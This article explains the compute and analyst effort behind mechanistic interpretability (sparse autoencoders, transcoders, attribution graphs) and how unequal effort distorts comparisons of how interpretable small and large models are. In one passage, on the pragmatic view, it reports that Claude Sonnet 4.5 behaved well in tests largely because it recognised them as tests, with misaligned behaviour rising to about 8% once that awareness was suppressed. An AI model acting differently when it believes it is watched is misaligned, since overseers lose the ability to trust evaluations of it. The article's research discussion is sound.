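# How interpretation compute and analyst effort affect claims that larger neural networks are easier or harder to understand

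## How researchers interpret a neural network and what they spend

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. Researchers break a trained network's internal activity into parts that a person can name, work out how those parts affect one another, and then alter some of them to see whether the output changes as expected. This takes computing and working time, often a great deal of both. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe mechanistic analysis as costly and often incomplete. Researchers seldom put the same amount of computing and working time into each network they compare, which matters for the long-running argument about whether larger networks are harder or easier to understand than small ones.

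### Inside a language model

The subject model (the network under study, as opposed to any tool that researchers train to interpret it) is nowadays usually a transformer, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for each possible next token. It consists of a stack of layers. For every token the model carries along a list of numbers, the residual stream, and each layer adds something to that list. Two components do the adding. Attention moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each position separately with a large bank of neurons. If $h_\ell$ stands for the list after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ for the list after that layer's attention has added its part, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

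$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

A model's activations are the numbers it computes on a particular run, and they change with every prompt. Its parameters are the weights, which stay fixed after training. Researchers measure computation in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations on numbers. Running a model forward takes roughly two FLOPs per parameter per token. Training takes roughly six because it also needs a backward pass to calculate how each parameter should change. Pretraining compute is therefore about 6 × parameters × training tokens. Interpretation compute is the total number of FLOPs in everything researchers later run to study the model.

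Examining neurons one at a time mostly fails to explain a language model, because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) mentions one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

The usual explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated in very small networks. A model can store more concepts than it has dimensions if it gives each concept its own direction and lets the directions overlap. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) argues that neurons have to share concepts when there are more concepts than neurons. The paper's example is three colours in two dimensions. Suppose the colours are arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only green is present, the reading along the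 red arrow is −½, which a cut-off at zero removes. If red and green are both present at full strength, each reads as ½ instead of 1. Superposition therefore works as long as few concepts are active at once. The two neurons, which are the axes of the plane, respond to a mixture of colours. How well the toy results carry over to large models is less certain, and Barez and colleagues list superposition among the field's hypotheses that still lack rigorous proof.

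### Dictionaries, transcoders and circuits

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network with one hidden layer that researchers train to undo this packing. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, write it as an encoder and a decoder:

$$\mathbf{f} = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

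Here $\mathbf{x}$ is an activation from the subject model. The encoder turns it into a much longer list $\mathbf{f}$ with one entry per feature, and $\sigma$ sets every entry below a threshold to zero, which leaves only a few. The decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions of the surviving features, each scaled by its entry. Those directions, the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, form the dictionary. Training adjusts all the weights to make this sum small:

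$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|\mathbf{f}\|_0.$$

The left-hand term penalises bad reconstruction and the right-hand term penalises every active feature. Two standard measures are L0, the average number of features active on a token, and reconstruction error, the squared error divided by the squared error of always guessing the average activation. A reconstruction error of 0 is perfect, and 0.1 means that the dictionary misses a tenth of the variance. The setting $\lambda$ controls the trade-off between the two measures. A low error alone is weak evidence of understanding because, as Shu and colleagues point out, an SAE with no sparsity term could reproduce its input without separating anything.

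Neither term refers to meaning, so a person or another language model has to look afterwards at the text on which a feature is active to find out whether it matches any concept. In 2024 Lieberum and colleagues wrote that the field had no agreed measure of SAE quality.

An SAE describes what is in the activations at one place, and leaves open how the model got from there to the next place. A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder, but takes the input of an MLP and learns to predict that MLP's output, so it stands in for a step of the computation. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) each feature reads at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a methods paper from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reconstruct the MLP output at layer $\ell$ as

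$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'},$$

where $\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$ holds the feature activations at layer $\ell'$. For the same number of features, a CLT needs about half as many decoder weights again for each layer of the model: roughly $L/2$ times as many as separate transcoders in a model with $L$ layers. What the extra compute buys is mostly less reading. On one analogy prompt about capital cities, the average path from the prompt to the answer had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with separate transcoders, which tended to show the same concept again at layer after layer.

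A circuit is a set of components or features together with the connections through which they produce a behaviour. Barez and colleagues distinguish two lines of research on circuits. In the first, researchers look for the components behind a whole capability, such as comparing numbers, and judge the result over a dataset of prompts. In the second, they explain a single output on a single prompt. Attribution graphs are an example of the second. Their nodes are the features that were active on the prompt, and their edges give the strength of each feature's effect on later features and on the output.

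### One study from start to finish

Ameisen and colleagues used an attribution graph to explain how an 18-layer research model completes a made-up acronym. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model continues with "DAG".

Before the team could investigate acronyms, it had to run the model over a large body of text and record its activations at every layer, using about 3 billion tokens for the largest dictionary. This step is easy to leave out of compute estimates, though it can be the largest part of the total. In measurements on Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) found that producing the activations took about 25 times as long as the dictionary's training passes over them. The dictionary in that test covered one layer. A bigger dictionary would change the ratio, but the subject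 model would still have to be run, and the compute needed to run it rises with its size regardless of the dictionary.

Researchers then have to store the activations. Ameisen and colleagues wrote theirs to a distributed file system. For two Gemma 2 models, Lieberum and colleagues needed about 17 pebibytes (a pebibyte is a little over a million gigabytes) to store activations for 8 billion tokens from every site in every layer. They estimate that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days still costs at most a tenth as much as generating them again. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), a software library for CLTs, cut storage for a 1-billion-parameter model from roughly 20 terabytes to 4, using a rounding scheme that introduced a 12.5% error into the activations.

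The team next trained the dictionary. For the 18-layer model, they trained CLTs with between 300,000 and 10 million features. The largest had an L0 of 88 and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. When the team replaced the model's MLPs with this CLT, the most likely next token stayed the same on half of a set of test prompts that excluded easy ones. The resulting copy of the model was too inaccurate to explain a particular output, so the team corrected it separately for each prompt. They added back the part that each reconstruction missed as an "error node", which nobody can interpret, and fixed the attention patterns at their values from the original run. By construction, the corrected copy matches the model exactly on that prompt.

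Only now does the acronym come in. To trace the circuit, the team computes an edge from each source feature $s$ to each later feature $t$,

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is how active the source is and $w_{s \to t}$ is the combined strength of all the direct routes between the two. The incoming edges of a feature add up to its input, so the graph accounts for every feature's activity. Getting the weights takes backward passes through the subject model, and the cost grows in proportion to the number of active features. With about a hundred of those at each token position, a ten-token prompt already has around a thousand. The raw graph can run to millions of edges, and a pruning program discards those with little influence on the output. It typically removes nine nodes in ten and gives up about 20% of the explained behaviour.

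The team labelled the remaining features by hand from example texts. They sometimes started from automatic labels, but the human ones were more reliable. They also grouped features with the same role. For instance, three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, but all that matters here is that the word begins with D. No automatic clustering method they tried did this grouping well enough. The resulting picture has three paths, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path runs through features for outputting that word's first letter in the right place to a feature for outputting "DAG". The word "National" hardly appears, probably because it acts through the attention patterns that the method holds fixed.

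The graph describes the copy, so the last step is to test it in the real model. The researchers reversed the sign of each feature group's activation, continued running the model, and looked at what changed. Suppressing "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features for saying "DA", as the graph predicted. The testing took some searching, because the team chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect on the output for each group. The group for saying "A" as the second letter, which held a single feature, showed a clear effect only at five times the usual strength. Ameisen and colleagues warn that the method all but guarantees the direct effects in such a test, so the informative part is whether effects two or more steps away match the graph.

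Reading time depends partly on how many nodes the researchers keep in the graph. On a similar acronym prompt, the team pruned one graph to several sizes and computed the completeness score for each, which measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features instead of error nodes. The score was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 (the default), and 0.58 with 27. An analyst who reads a larger graph therefore gets a more complete explanation of the same model. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) puts the working time at a few hours per circuit, even for prompts of only tens of words.

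### Paid once, or paid for every question

| Expense | Paid in | How often | What drives it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the model to collect activations | Compute | Once per model | Model size, number of tokens |
| Storing the activations | Disk space | Once per model | Tokens, layers, length of each activation |
| Training the dictionary | Compute | Once per model, plus trial runs | Number of features, tokens; for a CLT, also layers |
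| Labelling features | Compute or analyst hours | Either | Number of features labelled |
| Tracing a circuit | Compute | Per question | Model size, prompt length, L0 |
| Testing by intervention | Compute | Per question | Groups, strengths and layer ranges tried |
| Reading, grouping and writing up | Analyst hours | Mostly per question | Size of the pruned graph, failed attempts |

Ameisen and colleagues justify the large amount of compute used to train a CLT by spreading it over all the circuits that the CLT later helps to find. A dictionary used for a thousand questions takes far less compute per question than one used for a single case study. Researchers can also use tools that others have built. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) supplies SAEs and transcoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025)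 released software that draws attribution graphs for popular open models. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate*, needed only one graphics card for their circuit work because they used CLTs that others had trained and published.

Researchers can describe all of a network's features upfront or only the ones they need for each question. Chen and colleagues estimate that having language models describe one feature and score the description costs a little over two US cents. Describing all 524,288 features of a CLT for Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, would cost about $12,300. They described only the roughly 4,400 features that survived pruning on at least one of their 2,000 prompts, which cost about $103. Descriptions can be reused, so a later question adds only the cost of describing features that don't have one yet.

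The compute needed for tracing depends heavily on the method. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) notes that testing every candidate connection with its own intervention takes more compute as the number of components grows. Gradients give an estimate with less compute. Chen and colleagues needed one forward and backward pass per prompt, while feature-by-feature testing needed more than 4,000 forward passes.

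The line between the one-off and per-question columns is blurry for two reasons. One-off compute rarely means a single run, since nobody knows the right $\lambda$ in advance. *Gemma Scope* contains more than 400 SAEs in its main release, and over 2,000 counting the versions at different sparsity levels. Per-question effort also includes questions that lead nowhere. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the same method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, and got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are the successes, so if the failures took about as long, each success took several times the few hours spent on its own graph.

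Failure to find a feature is also hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues found that the language model Haiku often plans a rhyme before it writes the line. They found features for the planned word in about half of the poems they examined. For the other half, they could not tell whether the model had not planned or the dictionary of features had none for the word. A larger dictionary might have shown which explanation was right.

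The same doubt applies to comparisons between models. The largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7% and an L0 of 235. Both were worse than the 18-layer model's, although the Haiku CLT had three times as many features and was trained on about five times as many tokens. Haiku may be harder to interpret, or 30 million features may have been too few for it, since the error fell on both models as the team added features. When researchers report that they understood a larger model well or badly, it is therefore unclear how much of that comes from the model and how much from the compute and effort they used.

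## Why a comparison across model sizes must include effort

Two things changed between the 18-layer model and Haiku: the model, and the amount of work that Ameisen and colleagues put into its dictionary. To keep them apart, it helps to write a score for how well researchers understand a model as

$$S = S(M, E) \quad \text{for a given method},$$

where $M$ is the subject model and $E$ is the interpretation cost, meaning compute and analyst hours together. The score at every level of $E$ makes up the model's cost curve for that method. Papers usually report one point on the curve as if it were $S(M)$, a fact about the model, at whatever $E$ the researchers happened to spend.

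Readers often can't find out what $E$ was. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has a checklist that asks about the compute behind each experiment and whether failed or preliminary runs used more. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) answers "yes" based on one sentence about its computing environment. Earlier language-processing research was also reported incompletely. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) checked fifty random papers from a 2018 conference against its own list of what to report, and none covered all of it.

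The scoring method has to stay the same across model sizes because it can change a score more than the thing being studied does. In automated scoring, one language model describes a feature and another uses the description to predict where the feature is active. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found that on Pythia-160M, a small open model, the random choice of example texts accounted for 59% of the variance in one such score, and the choice of sparse autoencoder (SAE) for less than 7%. The average score ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 depending on which collection of texts they used. They did not test the effect of model size, but if two teams used different texts, that difference could easily hide a size effect of a few hundredths.

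$E$ is also awkward to use, because compute and analyst hours have no fixed conversion rate, so it is two numbers rather than one. The stated effort can differ from the actual effort. *Winning by Peeking* (2026), on software that builds machine-learning models automatically, describes a comparison in which three systems received the same time limit. Two treated it as a hard limit, while the third checked it only before starting another round, so it could run over. The same compute also yields less data from a larger model. At two FLOPs per parameter per token, 10²⁰ FLOPs is enough to collect activations for 50 billion tokens from a model with 1 billion parameters, but for only 500 million tokens from one with 100 billion.

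### Two cost curves that cross

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that one method gives the following cost curves, with $E$ in arbitrary units:

$$S_{\text{small}} = 0.80 - 0.30\,E^{-0.3}, \qquad S_{\text{large}} = 0.90 - 0.60\,E^{-0.3}.$$

| $E$ | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| 39 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Unlimited | 0.80 | 0.90 |

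The large model has the higher ceiling, but at any budget it is twice as far below its ceiling as the small model is below its own. The curves cross where $0.30\,E^{-0.3} = 0.10$, which gives $E = 3^{1/0.3} \approx 39$.

Suppose one team studies the small model with 10 units of effort and another studies the large model with 1,000. Their published scores are 0.65 and 0.82, which puts the large model ahead by 0.17. With equal effort on both models, the large model is behind by 0.05 at 10 units and ahead by 0.06 at 1,000. Even with unlimited effort on both, it would lead by only 0.10, so the published gap is too large at every level of effort.

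How much of the 0.17 gap comes from effort depends on whether we match effort by raising it on the small model or lowering it on the large one. Raising it to 1,000 on the small model closes 0.11 of the gap and leaves 0.06 for the difference between the models. Lowering it to 10 on the large model removes more than the whole gap, because extra effort makes more difference to the result on the large model.

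Curves like these do cross in practice, at least for task performance. Dodge and colleagues compared two text classifiers, a logistic regression and a small neural network, by trying 50 random training settings for each. They then calculated the expected score of the best of $n$ settings,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(V_1, \dots, V_n)\big],$$

where $V_i$ is the score with setting $i$. Logistic regression was ahead up to about ten settings, and the neural network after that. In another of their comparisons the best of three ways to represent words changed twice as the budget rose from under two hours of training to ten days. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) spells out what this means for model size: with a small tuning budget a researcher may find the smaller model better, and with a large budget the bigger one. Whether cost curves for interpretability cross in the same way is a question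 for experiments.

### How size changes effort

Size can affect a score by two routes:

$$\text{size} \to \text{score}, \qquad \text{size} \to \text{effort} \to \text{score}.$$

The second route exists because laboratories spend more on the models they care about, and those tend to be large. Haiku's larger dictionary is an example. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team urges other researchers to work on problems that matter for safety in modern models. The team's main example is Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The bias can also go the other way, because a small open model that many groups have studied for years may have received more work in total than a large one released last month.

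Which routes to count depends on the question. Someone asking whether larger networks are harder to understand needs the direct effect, which requires comparing networks at the same $E$. Counting both routes may be better for predicting whether understanding will keep pace with the models that companies release, since the extra effort will also affect how well people understand those models.

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) report results in which model size and interpretation effort are hard to separate. They trained language models with a built-in layer of more than 33,000 named concepts, using text they had labelled with those concepts, so much of the interpretation work took place during training. All four of their interpretability measures improved across a thousandfold range of training compute, and they conclude that by these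 measures a model becomes easier to understand as it scales. They used the same list of concepts at every size, so changes to the list can't explain the improvement. But the runs with more compute generally had both more parameters and more labelled text.

When Madsen and colleagues fitted each measure to parameters and tokens separately, they found that larger models were better at detecting the right concepts and at keeping the named concepts separate from the unnamed ones that the model learns for itself. But how well a concept's direction matched words related to its label depended mostly on the number of tokens, and in their standard next-token models the number of parameters made almost no difference. So on that measure, the improvement with scale came mostly from training on more labelled text. The models also learned language from the same text, so the experiment can't show how much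 of the gain came from the labels.

Publication adds a different bias, because researchers tend to publish the cases that worked. Suppose explanations of single prompts are equally likely to score anywhere between 0 and 1, on both a small model and a large one. The expected best of $n$ attempts is then $n/(n+1)$. A team that tries one prompt on the small model and nine on the large one, and publishes its best result for each, will on average report 0.5 and 0.9, even though the two models are equally easy to understand. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) addresses it for language-model benchmarks, where it can affect whether a tuned setup appears to beat the default. Matching the hours spent on the published cases doesn't remove this bias, because researchers would also have to count the failed attempts, as Lindsey and colleagues did.

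### When an unequal comparison still helps

Some comparisons survive unequal effort. Suppose that model A received the larger budget, $E_{\text{high}}$, and still scored lower than model B did with $E_{\text{low}}$. If more effort never lowers a score, then for every budget $E$ between the two,

$$S(A, E) \le S(A, E_{\text{high}}) < S(B, E_{\text{low}}) \le S(B, E).$$

B would therefore have won at any equal budget in that range. At either end of the range, its lead would be at least as large as the observed lead, and normally larger. On the invented curves, a large model with a budget of 15 scores 0.63 and a small model with a budget of 10 scores 0.65. With a budget of 10 each, the gap grows from 0.02 to 0.05. The argument does not cover budgets above $E_{\text{high}}$, and on these curves the large model leads at equal budgets above 39.

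This removes part of the doubt about Haiku, whose dictionary was worse than the 18-layer model's despite the larger budget. Adding features lowered the error on both models, so the condition about effort seems to hold. With equal resources in that range, Haiku's dictionary would very probably have been worse. We can't tell from this how a dictionary ten times larger would do, and reconstruction is only one part of understanding.

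When the model that received more effort scores higher, the extra effort might explain the whole lead, so the score alone doesn't show that the model is easier to understand. If laboratories do put more effort into larger models, a report that the larger model scored lower is stronger evidence than a report that it scored higher.

The assumption that more effort never lowers a score holds for the expected best of $n$ attempts, because researchers can always keep an earlier result. It can fail for analyst hours. An analyst who spends another week testing a circuit may discover that the explanation was wrong, which lowers the score even though the understanding has improved. The assumption is reasonable only if researchers apply the same tests at every budget.

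### Is interpretability a property of the model?

People who have seen the effort curves for both models could still disagree about which model is more interpretable, because they use the word to refer to different parts of the curve.

On the intrinsic view, interpretability belongs to the model, and researchers get closer to it as they put in more effort. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, supply much of the philosophy for it. They argue that a network that has learned to generalise already contains an explanation of its behaviour, namely the internal computation that leads from input to output. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that its steps match the model's activations layer by layer. They also state a conjecture, Strong Explanatory Optimism: humans could understand everything important about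 such a system, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. In the notation used here, interpretability would be

$$S^*(M) = \lim_{E \to \infty} S(M, E),$$

which exists if scores have an upper bound and effort never lowers them. The large model in the example is then the more interpretable one, and the small model is merely quicker to study. This is how people talk about most scientific objects. The structure of a protein doesn't depend on the laboratory's budget.

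But the limit can depend on the researcher's settings. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with dictionaries of increasing size on a toy network with 64 hidden neurons and counted the features they found, giving less weight to rare ones. With a moderate sparsity penalty, the count levelled off. With a weak penalty, it kept growing at every size they tried, as the SAE split single features into finer pieces. They liken this to a coastline whose measured length grows as the ruler gets shorter. They advise comparing networks only under identical settings, which may be enough to rank two models but doesn't give either a score that is independent of those settings.

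Limits are also hard to estimate from a finite range. Madsen and colleagues extrapolated their measures to unlimited training compute. For one family of models, the estimated ceiling on the five-point score for matching words to concepts was 3.92 when they fitted the curve to compute alone and 5.00 when they fitted it to parameters and tokens. They advise treating such ceilings as bounds. Extrapolating an effort curve from a few points would raise the same problem. The limit may also depend on the person interpreting the model, as well as on the model itself. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that a network might rely on "alien concepts" that no human can grasp, and they leave the argument for their optimism to later work.

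One version of the intrinsic view treats the computation needed to answer questions about a model as a property of the model's type. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) ranks types of model by this measure and proves, under standard assumptions, that a class of decision diagrams is strictly easier to interpret than multi-layer neural networks. However, the proof compares whole classes, so it can't rank two trained transformers of different sizes.

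On the relational view, a model is interpretable only relative to a method and a budget. Vaintrob (2025) makes a similar point about precision in *Dmitry's Koan*, arguing that people interpret a neural network only "at a given scale of precision". He notes that statistics on runs of three or four tokens account for almost all the improvement in prediction loss between an untrained network and a large Llama model. Nobody would call those statistics an explanation of Llama, since even a much smaller transformer predicts text better. A score based on the share of loss explained would make models of very different sizes look almost equally well understood. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept the point about precision, although they think the target of explanation is in the model, and add that the measure of precision is also a choice. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, called the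 task of interpretation underspecified and questioned the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not.

If the relational view is right, $S(M)$ has no value until someone specifies the effort $E$, so it's a mistake to call effort a confound, meaning an outside factor that distorts the measurement of something else. The crossing curves are the best case for this view, because once both curves are known, it is hard to say what further fact could settle which model is more interpretable. If one curve lies above the other at every budget, the ranking is still the same for everyone who uses that method. Effort does become a confound once the question specifies a budget. If someone asks which model scores higher at a budget of 1,000, a study that used only 10 on one of them gives a biased answer.

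The third view is that what matters for safety is how much researchers can understand with a realistic budget. The DeepMind team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, aims to limit open-ended exploration to two weeks at a time, and would judge even ambitious reverse-engineering by its results on tasks. The Sonnet 4.5 audit shows the appeal of this view. The model had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, largely because it could tell that they were tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for that awareness from its activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They had found the direction with a single pair of contrasting prompts and understood little else about the model's internal workings. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, applies a similar standard to monitoring. As Robert Wiblin summarised it after interviewing him in July 2025,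 picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should be a real help alongside other techniques.

Critics of the practical view worry about what a short budget rules out. One reader, commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, asked others to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans they expected to work within ten years. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) argues that judging interpretability against cheaper methods preserves whichever methods beat the benchmark, whether or not they produced understanding. On the invented curves, for example, a team that ran a pilot at a budget of 10 would see the large model doing worse and might stop before reaching 39, where the curves cross. The DeepMind team itself grants that more ambitious goals might work with more time and investment.

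A realistic budget also means little without a required score, which depends on how the explanation will be used. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that guaranteeing a model's behaviour may require a far more precise explanation than monitoring or steering it does. On the invented curves, reaching a score of 0.60 takes a budget of about 4 for the small model and 10 for the large one. Reaching 0.75 takes about 390 for the small model and 100 for the large one. No budget gets the small model to 0.85, while the large one requires about 4,000.

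## Published compute figures for dictionaries and transcoders

The compute budgets on those curves are hypothetical. Real figures are scarce because most teams release a dictionary without saying how much compute they used to make it. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have published enough to separate the compute a larger model requires from the compute researchers choose to use on it.

### Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2

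In 2024 Lieberum and colleagues trained the 400-odd SAEs of Gemma Scope, which have over 30 million features in total, and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. They put the compute at over 20% of that used to train GPT-3. In their announcement, they gave it as about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B, excluding the compute used to run the larger model that Gemma 2 9B learned to imitate. The two figures agree. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so a fifth of its training compute is about 6.3 × 10²² FLOPs. Gemma 2 9B was trained on 8 trillion tokens, and 15% of its training compute is about 6.5 × 10²² FLOPs.

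Most of this seems to have gone on training the same dictionaries several times over. An SAE has one encoder weight and one decoder weight for each pairing of a feature with a dimension of the activation. At six FLOPs per weight per token, training one costs about

$$C_{\text{SAE}} \approx 12\,F\,d\,T,$$

where $F$ is the number of features, $d$ the model's width (the length of its residual stream) and $T$ the number of training tokens. Adding this up over every SAE that Lieberum and colleagues list gives about 1.2 × 10²² FLOPs if they trained each one once. But the 2,000-odd versions they released come to nearly five sparsity levels per dictionary. Five runs each would bring the total to a little under 6 × 10²², close to the published figure. If the versions were spread evenly, roughly four-fifths of the compute bought extra sparsity settings.

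Very little of it went to the largest model:

| Suite | Model | SAEs on every layer | Wider or extra SAEs | Dictionaries spanning layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 2B | 16K and 65K features | Up to 1M features, one to three layers | None |
| Gemma Scope | 9B | 16K and 131K | Up to 1M, one to three layers | None |
| Gemma Scope | 27B | None | 131K, three layers | None |
| Gemma Scope 2 | 270M, 1B | 16K and 262K | Up to 1M, four layers | CLTs over all layers; crosscoders over four |
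| Gemma Scope 2 | 4B, 12B, 27B | 16K and 262K | Up to 1M, four layers | Crosscoders over four layers |

By the same arithmetic, the three dictionaries for the 27B model took about 1.5% of the training compute. Covering all three sites in each of the model's 46 layers with the same number of features would have taken about 8 × 10²¹ FLOPs per sparsity setting, two-thirds of what a single setting took for the rest of the suite. The team would also have had to store nearly twice as much data. A researcher using Gemma Scope to compare the 9B and 27B models would have had more than 250 dictionaries for the 9B model and three for the 27B model.

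Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, closed that gap for SAEs. Google DeepMind's announcement of *Gemma Scope 2* reports about 110 petabytes of stored data, roughly five times as much as before, and over a trillion trained parameters. It gives no FLOP figure, so the total compute can't be compared with the 2024 figure.

Coverage still decreases with model size, but less obviously. *Gemma Scope 2* includes cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) only for models up to 1B. For larger models it has crosscoders, which reconstruct several layers at once (here four), but no CLTs. Its SAEs also come in the same sizes for every model, so larger models get fewer features per dimension. An SAE with 16,384 features has about 26 per dimension on the 270M model, which has 640 dimensions, and about three on the 27B model, which has 5,376.

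Users may well reduce the coverage further. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* suggests using transcoders with 16K features instead of 262K for circuit work, because the compute can grow very large on the bigger models. Researchers who follow this advice only where they have to will use a smaller dictionary for the 27B model than for the 1B model.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, provides SAEs for every layer of dense models up to 27 billion parameters. The number of features rises with the width of the model, at 16 per dimension, from 32K per layer for a 1.7B model to 80K for the 27B one. Treating models of different sizes "the same" therefore means holding the number of features per dimension constant in this suite, whereas the previous suite holds the number of features constant.

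### What a cross-layer transcoder costs

The formula for an SAE needs one change to work for a CLT. The encoder still has $F \times d$ weights, but in a model with $L$ layers the decoder has about $L/2$ times as many, since each feature writes to several layers. The training cost is therefore

$$C_{\text{CLT}} \approx 6\,F\,d\left(1 + \frac{L}{2}\right)T,$$

with $F$ now counting features across all layers. Ameisen and colleagues estimated what training a CLT would take for two of the Gemma 2 models, and the formula comes within 3% of both estimates:

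| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 2 million | 5 million | 2.5 |
| Training tokens | 1 billion | 3 billion | 3 |
| Model width | 2,304 | 3,584 | 1.56 |
| 1 + layers/2 | 14 | 22 | 1.57 |
| FLOPs by the formula | 3.9 × 10²⁰ | 7.1 × 10²¹ | 18.3 |
| FLOPs estimated by Ameisen and colleagues | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 6.9 × 10²¹ | 18.2 |
| Hours on one H100 graphics card | 210 | 3,844 | 18.3 |

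The formula depends on the widths, so they are worth checking. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, a study by chanind-goodfire for the interpretability company Goodfire, gives a width of 2,304 for the 2B model. For the 9B model, Lieberum and colleagues needed about 100 tebibytes to store 8 billion activations from one site at four bytes per number. That is roughly 3,400 numbers per activation, which is consistent with a width of 3,584 given the rounding.

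The CLT for the larger model took 18 times as much compute, but only a factor of 1.56 × 1.57 ≈ 2.4 comes from the model's architecture. The remaining factor of 2.5 × 3 = 7.5 comes from using more features and more tokens. With 2 million features and a billion tokens on both models, the 9B CLT would have taken 2.4 times as much compute as the 2B one, while the 9B model has about 3.5 times as many parameters.

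The factor of 7.5 may be necessary, because a larger model may represent more concepts, in which case 2 million features would describe it less well. But Ameisen and colleagues did not derive the numbers from any such requirement. In their own runs they increased training steps slightly more slowly than the number of features, and they describe the rule as a rough best guess from earlier experiments.

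The number of training tokens seems to be the least certain part of the estimate. Lieberum and colleagues trained each SAE on 4 to 16 billion tokens. *DLM-Scope* (2026) used 150 million per SAE on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, about 27 times fewer than the low end of that range. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used even fewer for some of its 64K-feature SAEs for Qwen3-8B. In one configuration, loss recovered (the share of the model's predictive performance that survives when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation) was 0.984 after 5 million tokens and 0.989 after 500 million. An automated score for how well descriptions fit the features rose from 0.852 to 0.866. According to the paper's subtitle, good functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features, so a dictionary trained on few tokens could score well with features that another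 training run would not find. Still, if a hundredfold difference in tokens barely changes the usual scores, a threefold difference between two models could easily reflect researchers' habits.

Collecting a billion tokens' worth of activations from the 2B model takes about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, just over 1% of the CLT's training compute. For the small one-layer dictionary on Mistral-7B, however, collecting the activations took far longer than training the dictionary. How much the subject model's size affects total compute therefore depends on how large a dictionary researchers train.

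### Depth, and a way around it

*Gemma Scope 2* says the compute for naive multi-layer dictionaries grows with the square of the number of layers, whereas $L$ appears only once in the formula above. The difference depends on which feature count researchers hold constant. If they fix the total, $F$, a deeper model only gives each feature more layers to write to. If they fix the number per layer, $F$ also grows with $L$, and compute grows roughly with $L^2$. The number of decoder matrices grows in the same way, because there is one for each pair of a layer that reads and a layer that receives. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers and 351 such pairs, while Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers and 1,953 pairs.

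This probably explains why the CLTs stop at 1B. By the formula, a CLT with 524,288 features has about 8.5 billion parameters on the 1B model. On the 27B model it would have about 90 billion, over three times as many as the model itself.

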